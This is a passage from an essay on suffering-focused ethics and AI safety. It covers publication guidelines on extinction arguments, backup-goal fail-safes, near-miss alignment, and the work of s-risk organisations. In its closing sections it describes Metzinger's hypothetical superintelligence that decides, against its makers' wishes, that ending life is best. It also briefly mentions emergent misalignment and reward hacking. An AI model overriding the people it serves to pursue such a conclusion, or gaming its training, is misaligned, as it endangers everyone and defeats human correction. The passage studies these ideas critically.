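| Argue that the future is bad and that nobody should act alone | 20% | 0.5% | 3 |

With these invented numbers, halving pessimism helps as much as halving unilateralism. Silence backfires if unilateralism more than doubles as a result. Nobody has measured any of these effects, so the choice depends on which of the two beliefs writers can change.

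Vollmer and colleagues wanted more writing about cooperation, and they listed nine texts that people could cite. But some of the best arguments against trying to end all life are hard to make without drawing attention to that option. Two examples are that a failed attempt would probably increase suffering and that another species might colonise space in our place. If writers leave these arguments out, a reader who has already thought of destroying the world will find general advice about cooperation but no reply to his reasoning.

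The guidelines also justify restraint partly because many theoretical articles about such questions already exist. That makes another article less valuable, but it also makes silence less effective, since anyone looking for reasons to think the future will be bad can easily find them. If careful writers leave the subject alone, readers will get more of their arguments from people who don't care how others might use them. But a respected researcher can make an idea seem more credible than an anonymous website can, and a text is hard to withdraw once it has inspired someone. The Palm Springs bombing six years later doesn't settle the question, because there is no good evidence of whether or how these researchers' work affected the bomber.

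Private guidelines also make writers harder to trust. Suppose a suffering-focused writer says that the future could be good and that nobody should try to prevent it. If readers later learn that she was following confidential advice on how to sound less alarming, they may wonder whether she meant it. The foundation told writers to put honesty first, but that could reassure only people who had seen the guidelines. Distrust grew on the other side too. Knutsson wrote that he took some precautions for his safety, mainly because he feared that someone who cared intensely about a vast, valuable future might see him as an obstacle to it. He added that he didn't expect any of the people he named to hurt him.

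It is easy to defend asking writers not to describe methods of mass killing or praise those who would use them, since a philosophical argument needs neither. Asking people not to argue that the future will be bad is much harder to justify, because that claim might be true and it matters to decisions about how to spend money on the long-term future. If only its opponents discuss it freely, effective altruists could become too confident that human survival is good.

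### From guidelines to open debate

The Center on Long-Term Risk took over the foundation's work on s-risks in 2020, according to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* (2020). The centre had planned to reassess the guidelines by the end of that year but postponed this to 2021. It then talked to staff at Open Philanthropy and extended its commitment. It is unclear whether the commitment still applies.

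Despite the guidelines, people have continued to post the kind of pessimistic remarks on the EA Forum that Vollmer and colleagues had worried about. In the *Discussion Thread* for the forum's debate week in March 2025, one participant wrote that the far future seems net negative on our current trajectory, so reducing extinction risk makes things worse. Another, who identified as a negative utilitarian, saw "nothing bad about extinction itself" and wanted to focus on improving lives. A third thought that some extinction events could massively reduce suffering on Earth, but considered it unlikely that one would end all sentient life.

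Somebody asked the first participant why one shouldn't work to increase the risk of extinction if the future is net negative. The participant answered that this would be hard to do without breaking many good rules, such as those against lying and killing. In another comment, someone added that one could still try to persuade people to stop working on extinction risks without violating such norms. In 2019, Vollmer had also said that honest, civil advocacy of other priorities seemed fine to him, though he thought advocating voluntary human extinction might inspire riskier content.

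It is mildly encouraging that, at least in this exchange, open pessimism let someone ask about violence and let others argue against it. But forum users who post in front of their peers are probably not the people most likely to attack anyone, and the thread can't show what its silent readers concluded. A week of forum debate also doesn't show how freely researchers write when they depend on a funder who disagrees with them.

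Around the same time, almost six years after Torges had asked Knutsson about changing a paper's title, a forum user recommended his new article on the ethics of risk as a contribution to the debate.

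## How the suspicion affects AI safety proposals

Beckstead's guidelines encouraged longtermists to discuss ways of designing AI so that it does less harm if alignment fails. Lukas Gloor had called these fail-safe measures in *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016), and thought people who want to reduce suffering should particularly emphasize them. People can support these measures without wanting the world to end. But because the measures are meant for cases in which it may be too late to save humanity, someone who has heard the world destruction argument can easily read them as plans for an acceptable kind of extinction.

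### What fail-safe measures are

Gloor defines a fail-safe measure as one that makes an AI cause less suffering than it otherwise would if people lose control of it, whether or not the measure makes losing control less likely. He thought a utopia would require the right people to build the first superintelligent AI, choose good values for it, work out how to program those values, and protect the system from many failures that are hard to foresee. He thought avoiding the worst outcomes might be much easier, and that work on this was neglected.

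Besides creating digital minds as tools, an uncontrolled AI might simulate evolution in such detail that the simulated animals feel pain. Gloor suggested that the amount of suffering depends partly on the AI's goal. An AI designed to make as many paperclips as possible, a stock example in this field, would turn nearly everything into paperclips and leave few resources for simulations. An AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip would have no other use for a galaxy's resources, so it could use them to simulate every possible threat. If people are going to lose control of an AI anyway, Gloor would prefer it to be the first kind. Someone who cares only about human survival would see little difference, since either AI could kill everyone.

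Two of Gloor's proposals are meant to make AI fail gracefully. Designers could give a system a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than its main one, which takes over if the main goal fails certain safety tests. Researchers who don't expect their experiments to produce a powerful system could train on harmless dummy goals in case one does. Gloor saw two difficulties with backup goals. People with different values would have to agree on the safety tests, and the backup would have to take over only when it should.

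### Why they can look like plans for extinction

Gloor summed up graceful failure as "the end of the world, but it could have been (much) worse". Planning for such a failure needn't be sinister, just as fitting a car with airbags doesn't mean accepting crashes. But people who make airbags also want to avoid crashes, whereas an absolute negative utilitarian would see nothing wrong with an AI that painlessly killed everyone and then shut down. A critic may therefore wonder how hard she would try to prevent it.

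Other passages in Gloor's paper could add to this worry. He wrote that, from a suffering-focused perspective, human extinction isn't the main reason to be concerned about AI. He thought people working on fail-safe measures could worry less about controlling an AI in general, as long as they could steer it away from the worst outcomes. He also said his institute had been slow to look at such measures because it had focused on whether AI safety as a whole would reduce or increase suffering. Someone who expects to die if AI safety fails may be alarmed that the institute treated this as an open question.

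Gloor didn't recommend letting humanity die, though. He hoped others would achieve the best outcome, and he warned against speeding up AI development. He also claimed that his measures would be positive or at worst "unobjectionable" under virtually all other value systems. Whether that is true of a given measure depends on how it affects the chance of a good future.

### One backup goal and three futures

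Suppose that, without a fail-safe measure, advanced AI has a 60% chance of leading to a good future, a 35% chance of leading to an empty universe and a 5% chance of leading to a future filled with suffering. Researchers then propose a backup goal that would lead to an empty universe in four out of five cases where AI would otherwise have led to a future filled with suffering.

If the backup never takes over by mistake, it leaves the chance of a good future unchanged. But it might mistakenly shut down one in six of the AIs that would have produced a good future. The table compares the two possibilities. The upside-focused score gives a good future 100 points, an empty universe 0 and a future filled with suffering −100. The suffering-focused score differs only in giving a good future −1, because even that future contains some suffering.

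| | Good future | Empty universe | Filled with suffering | Upside-focused score | Suffering-focused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 60% | 35% | 5% | 55 | −5.6 |
| Reliable backup | 60% | 39% | 1% | 59 | −1.6 |
| Backup with false alarms | 50% | 49% | 1% | 49 | −1.5 |

Both views rank the reliable backup above no backup. They disagree only about the backup with false alarms, which the upside-focused view ranks last and the suffering-focused view ranks first. The reliable backup already gives the suffering-focused researcher 4 of the 4.1 points she could hope for, so she would gain very little from the false alarms, while an upside-focused person would lose 10 points. Leaving the false alarms out would be an easy moral trade for her.

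The upside-focused person would accept the backup only if it shut down fewer than one in 15 of the AIs that would have produced a good future. By the suffering-focused person's values, there is no reason to reduce these false alarms, because each additional one makes the result slightly better. Even if she is honest, she might spend all her time checking whether the backup misses futures filled with suffering, and never check for false alarms.

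An upside-focused outsider can't inspect the design and has heard only that the backup cuts the chance of a future filled with suffering from 5% to 1%. If he assigns probability q to the backup having false alarms, his expected score is 59 − 10q if he accepts it and 55 if he refuses. He should refuse if q is above 40%, and learning that the researcher is a negative utilitarian could reasonably raise his estimate above that. If he refuses a backup that is in fact reliable, he and the researcher each lose 4 points.

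The percentages are invented, but Gloor made the same distinction in 2018. He imagined a future that is wonderful for nearly everyone, except that some people suffer because of a particular problem. A solution that removed the problem and left the rest of the future intact would be good according to almost all value systems, while one that removed the whole future along with the problem would be good according to only a few that focus strongly on suffering. He thought moral uncertainty and cooperation were strong reasons to look for solutions most people would approve of.

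### Near misses

Suffering-focused people can also have reason to worry about ordinary alignment research. Gloor concluded in 2018 that such research is probably good from a downside-focused view, but he wasn't sure, because it might make near misses more likely, meaning AIs whose goals are almost right. A random goal has no particular connection to sentient beings, but an AI meant to fill the universe with happy minds might fill it with suffering ones if its designers defined happiness wrongly.

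Gloor described several other ways an attempt at alignment could nearly succeed but turn out badly. The designers might succeed in giving an AI their own values, but those values might include hatred of some group. They might commit the AI to a definition of suffering that ignores simple digital minds. A hostile AI might also threaten to cause suffering to extort resources from an AI that cares about preventing it. Gloor thought most flawed attempts at alignment would lead to no more suffering than a typical uncontrolled AI would, but a few could be exceptionally bad.

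Suppose alignment research changes the chances in the example from 60%, 35% and 5% to 65%, 29% and 6%. The upside-focused score rises from 55 to 59, but the suffering-focused score falls from −5.6 to −6.65. A suffering-focused person would then have a reason to oppose the research.

This assumes that an uncontrolled AI would leave the universe empty, but Gloor expected it to create vast numbers of minds for its own purposes. If the uncontrolled AI in the second outcome would cause more than 17.5% as much suffering as the worst future, the same research improves the suffering-focused score. Whether the two views disagree therefore depends partly on what an uncontrolled AI would do.

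Gloor expected alignment research to be roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused people if researchers paid little attention to near misses, and strongly positive if they took care to avoid them. He favoured AIs that people can still correct after switching them on. He also liked the idea of first building an AI with limited effects on the world, which could prevent an arms race without having to represent human values in full. Many alignment researchers want these things too, but he thought their differences with downside-focused people might grow if people came to believe little time was left.

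A commenter complained that Gloor's "downside-focused" category combined people who should want opposite things. The commenter wrote that absolute and lexical negative utilitarians "should, perhaps, really be trying to blow up the world", while weak negative utilitarians might want humanity to survive and colonize space.

Gloor answered that moral views fall into roughly two clusters when people apply them to the long-term future, even if the underlying theories differ. He said nobody should sabotage other people's efforts, whatever their values, because there are much more cooperative ways to get what one wants. He imagined two altruists who both consider creating happiness a tenth as important as reducing suffering. One is optimistic about the future and the other has become pessimistic. The pessimist could feel tempted to sabotage the optimist's work even though they share the same values,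 but Gloor thought sabotage would do no good.

This is sensible advice for everyone, but the commenter could still be right about what the strictest theories imply. The advice also wouldn't solve the problem with the backup goal, because a researcher who followed it would never wreck another team's project but might still neglect the false alarms in her own.

### How outsiders could tell the difference

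A researcher can't prove that her motives are good, but she can make them matter less. She could start by stating how her proposal would affect the chance of a good future as well as the chance of terrible suffering. Nobody can measure the chance of a good future to within a few percentage points, but if she tests a backup goal on existing systems, she can measure how often it takes over when the main goal was working properly, and publish the result. She can also say whether the project would take people or computing power away from alignment research.

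A review by someone with different values would help more, because he has a motive to look for false alarms that she lacks. Suppose the outsider in the example thinks the backup is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. Without more information, he refuses it and keeps his 55 points. If he can learn from a review which kind it is, he can accept a reliable backup and refuse an unreliable one, raising his expected score to 57. Suffering-focused reviewers could do the same for alignment proposals, where they have more reason to look for near misses.

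Taken literally, a public commitment not to raise extinction risk might rule out even the reliable backup, though such a commitment seems to be exactly what critics want. The reliable backup raises the chance of an empty universe from 35% to 39% because it replaces futures full of suffering with empty ones. This makes extinction more likely if humans would have been alive and in agony in those futures, but not if they would already have been extinct. A commitment not to reduce the chance of a good future would be better, since it allows the reliable backup and forbids the other one.

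Existing commitments, such as Gloor's advice not to increase extinction risks, are less specific. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* recommends taking moral cooperation into account "for all our decisions". Someone who intended to break such a promise could still make it, but once it is public, colleagues and funders can hold them to it.

Support from people who aren't suffering-focused is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on trusting the person who makes the proposal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, defends a similar idea in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017). He calls a risk hyperexistential if the outcome would be worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He thinks an AI's design should be very different from any design that could lead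 to such an outcome.

If an AI contained a complete description of human values, V, a single sign error could make it pursue −V, the worst future by those values. Someone trying to extort concessions from the AI could also use V to work out the most effective threat.

Yudkowsky considers giving the AI a utility function that penalizes some harmless object more than anything else, such as a sheet of paper with a certain code written on it. If the function's sign were reversed, the AI would fill the universe with those sheets instead of with misery. But he expects this patch to fail. The AI would notice that the sheets are a danger only because its utility function penalizes them, so it would leave that penalty out when it designed its successor.

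He prefers not to give early AIs a full description of human values. People could build an AI for limited tasks and have it avoid death and fates worse than death without distinguishing between them. If an error made the AI seek what it was meant to avoid, it might still kill everyone, but it wouldn't know which outcomes people consider worse than death.

Yudkowsky also gives a reason to think such precautions needn't sacrifice much. He argues that any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it, so designers can't stay far from extinction. Far fewer designs would lead to fates worse than extinction, so those are easier to stay well away from. Someone can therefore want fail-safe measures while caring a great deal about human survival. Any particular measure could still produce false alarms, though, and Yudkowsky offers no probabilities.

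Other longtermists have argued more generally for looking beyond survival. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects the principle that longtermists should only try to reduce existential risk, arguing that many other interventions can also substantially affect the long-term future. If that is right, someone's interest in the quality of the future is not evidence that they are indifferent to survival.

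### What the s-risk organisations work on

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* took up Gloor's suggestion to complement alignment research with measures to limit the damage if it fails. Much of the centre's recent work is closer to mainstream AI safety. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes a programme on the personas that language models adopt. The centre's staff helped write the original paper on emergent misalignment, in which models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour become malicious more generally. They also led work on inoculation prompting, a simple technique for preventing this. In research it had not yet published, the centre studied whether training AIs on zero-sum games makes them spiteful.

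Another programme is about bargaining between powerful AIs. The centre hopes they will use safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how they bargain that leave every party at least as well off, however the bargaining turns out. For example, two AIs might agree in advance to settle a dispute by simulating a war rather than fighting one. In 2025, the centre began drafting policies on this for AI companies. It planned to turn them into concrete requests in 2026, with advice from other s-risk researchers and from contacts at the companies.

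These projects don't require anyone to accept extinction, and people who hope for a flourishing future also have reason to fear malicious AIs and wars between them. The centre also studies how its own proposals might backfire, as a sceptical outsider would want, but it says that much of this research isn't public. There may be good reasons for keeping it private, but outsiders then can't check whether the centre has considered the harms that matter most to them.

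The Center for Reducing Suffering works more on ethics and governance. Its *Essay contest* is about how space governance could help reduce suffering, and the announcement names reducing s-risks as its top priority. The organisation is trying to raise $100,000 by March 2027 to hire one or two researchers in AI or space governance, and plans to start a working group on s-risks and AI governance in January 2027.

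The essay *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* recommends several measures that people already support for other reasons, including better monitoring of AI systems, restrictions on their use, and international cooperation. It proposes examining whether existing policies would also reduce suffering and, where appropriate, how to modify them. An upside-focused reader would want to know whether these changes would make a good future less likely.

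*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* argues that aligning AI with society's current values could make today's moral blind spots permanent. It also warns of uncontrolled AI that is successfully aligned with flawed human values. Someone who thinks alignment is humanity's best hope may read this as an argument against working on alignment. But the paper recommends responsible human control of AI and international cooperation, neither of which requires giving up on alignment.

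The suspicion also persists among philosophers. Richard Yetter Chappell has urged people not to "valorize" the void, and thinks any adequate moral theory must recognise that utopia is better than an empty universe. Absolute negative utilitarians can't accept this, but many other suffering-focused people can. The Center for Reducing Suffering has published a post on whether suffering-focused ethics valorises the void.

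### How much of the distrust is documented

The clearest evidence of distrust is that Open Philanthropy was ambivalent about the Effective Altruism Foundation's work in 2019, though it still gave the foundation a grant. The foundation feared that alignment researchers might exclude suffering-focused people, but it gave no examples of this happening. The commenter who mentioned blowing up the world was describing what a theory implies and didn't accuse anyone of planning to do it.

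Public information about the organisations' funding doesn't settle much either. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its donors. Its 2023 budget was significantly smaller than the previous year's because of a funding shortfall, but funding can fall short for many reasons. According to its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center for Reducing Suffering depended entirely on individual donors and was exploring opportunities to apply for external funding. Any claim that larger funders had turned it down, let alone because of the world destruction argument, would be a guess.

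Some evidence also suggests that researchers concerned with s-risks are accepted. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic followed up the research on emergent misalignment, and that Anthropic found inoculation prompting effective against reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it. The centre also received a record number of applications for its 2025 summer fellowship. So an interest in s-risks doesn't seem to prevent researchers from working with others when the results are useful regardless of one's values. Backup goals for a world in which humanity has already lost control would be a harder test of this cooperation.

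There is therefore little direct evidence that these organisations have lost funding, staff or influence because of distrust. The backup example gives a reason to expect such losses, but it relies on an inference about how people would think.

### A machine that decides life should end

People have also worried that an AI might reach the negative utilitarian's conclusion by itself. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that knows more than we do about facts and ethics, fully respects our interests and wants to help us. It discovers that biological creatures almost never achieve a positive or even a neutral balance in their lives. It also concludes that reducing suffering matters more to us, on reflection, than increasing happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it decides that non-existence is in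 the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

People in the story can't accept this because of what Metzinger calls existence bias, an evolved tendency to do almost anything to stay alive. He expects that humanity would immediately declare war on such a machine.

Metzinger wants to show that an AI could be well-meaning, do what its makers intended, and still reach a conclusion they found horrifying. He stresses that he isn't predicting this. He admits that the AI might be wrong about how bad our lives are, or that we could make it wrong. It might help us change our brains so that our lives were worth living, though wild animals would still suffer.

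Metzinger's story differs from Smart's in that he imagines a machine trying to persuade us to end our existence peacefully. But an AI that only minimised suffering would have no reason to stop at persuasion if painless killing worked better. It might also be so powerful that the risks of failure, retaliation or a bad reputation wouldn't deter it, and these are some of the main reasons for a human negative utilitarian to hold back.

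In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor doubts that there is one correct way to teach a machine ethics. If the machine learned our values from our choices, it would never conclude that our wish to live was a bias. If it worked out what we would want if we were better informed and more consistent, the answer would depend on how its designers told it to resolve our inconsistencies. An AI that reached Metzinger's conclusion would therefore be following judgement calls that its creators had made, perhaps without realising they had made them. Gloor would give more weight to the machine's view if it could persuade people by argument, without trickery.

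His own proposal is an AI that helps everyone understand their goals and then pursues a compromise between them. He wants a vision of the future with broad support, comparatively little suffering, and safeguards against catastrophic failure, and he thinks the need for broad support most probably rules out universal anti-natalism. He compares complaining about small traces of suffering in a utopia to a spoiled child complaining about the colour of a new car, a view far removed from wanting to destroy a paradise to prevent a pinprick.

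Gloor's reply makes it important to know what values AI systems have in practice. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tests language models with a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure utilitarian attitudes in people. The original questionnaire has nine statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five are about helping everyone impartially, even when this requires self-sacrifice, and the other four are about harming some people for the greater good. The benchmark has ten times as many statements, to test models more thoroughly.

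Such a test can show whether a model tends to agree with utilitarian ideas, but it wasn't designed to distinguish classical from negative utilitarianism. A model could approve of giving money away and still refuse to use the ruler's weapon. In less formal experiments, several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, were asked whether anything matters. Their answers mentioned suffering, wellbeing and consciousness, but that doesn't amount to a view about extinction.

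No one seems to have published a test of how language models respond to Smart's case itself. A good test would also include the cases in which happier beings replace everyone, since a model might reject one kind of killing and accept the other. It would have to vary the wording, and it would be more informative if the models had to act as well as answer questions, because a model that condemns the ruler in conversation might behave differently when pursuing a goal.
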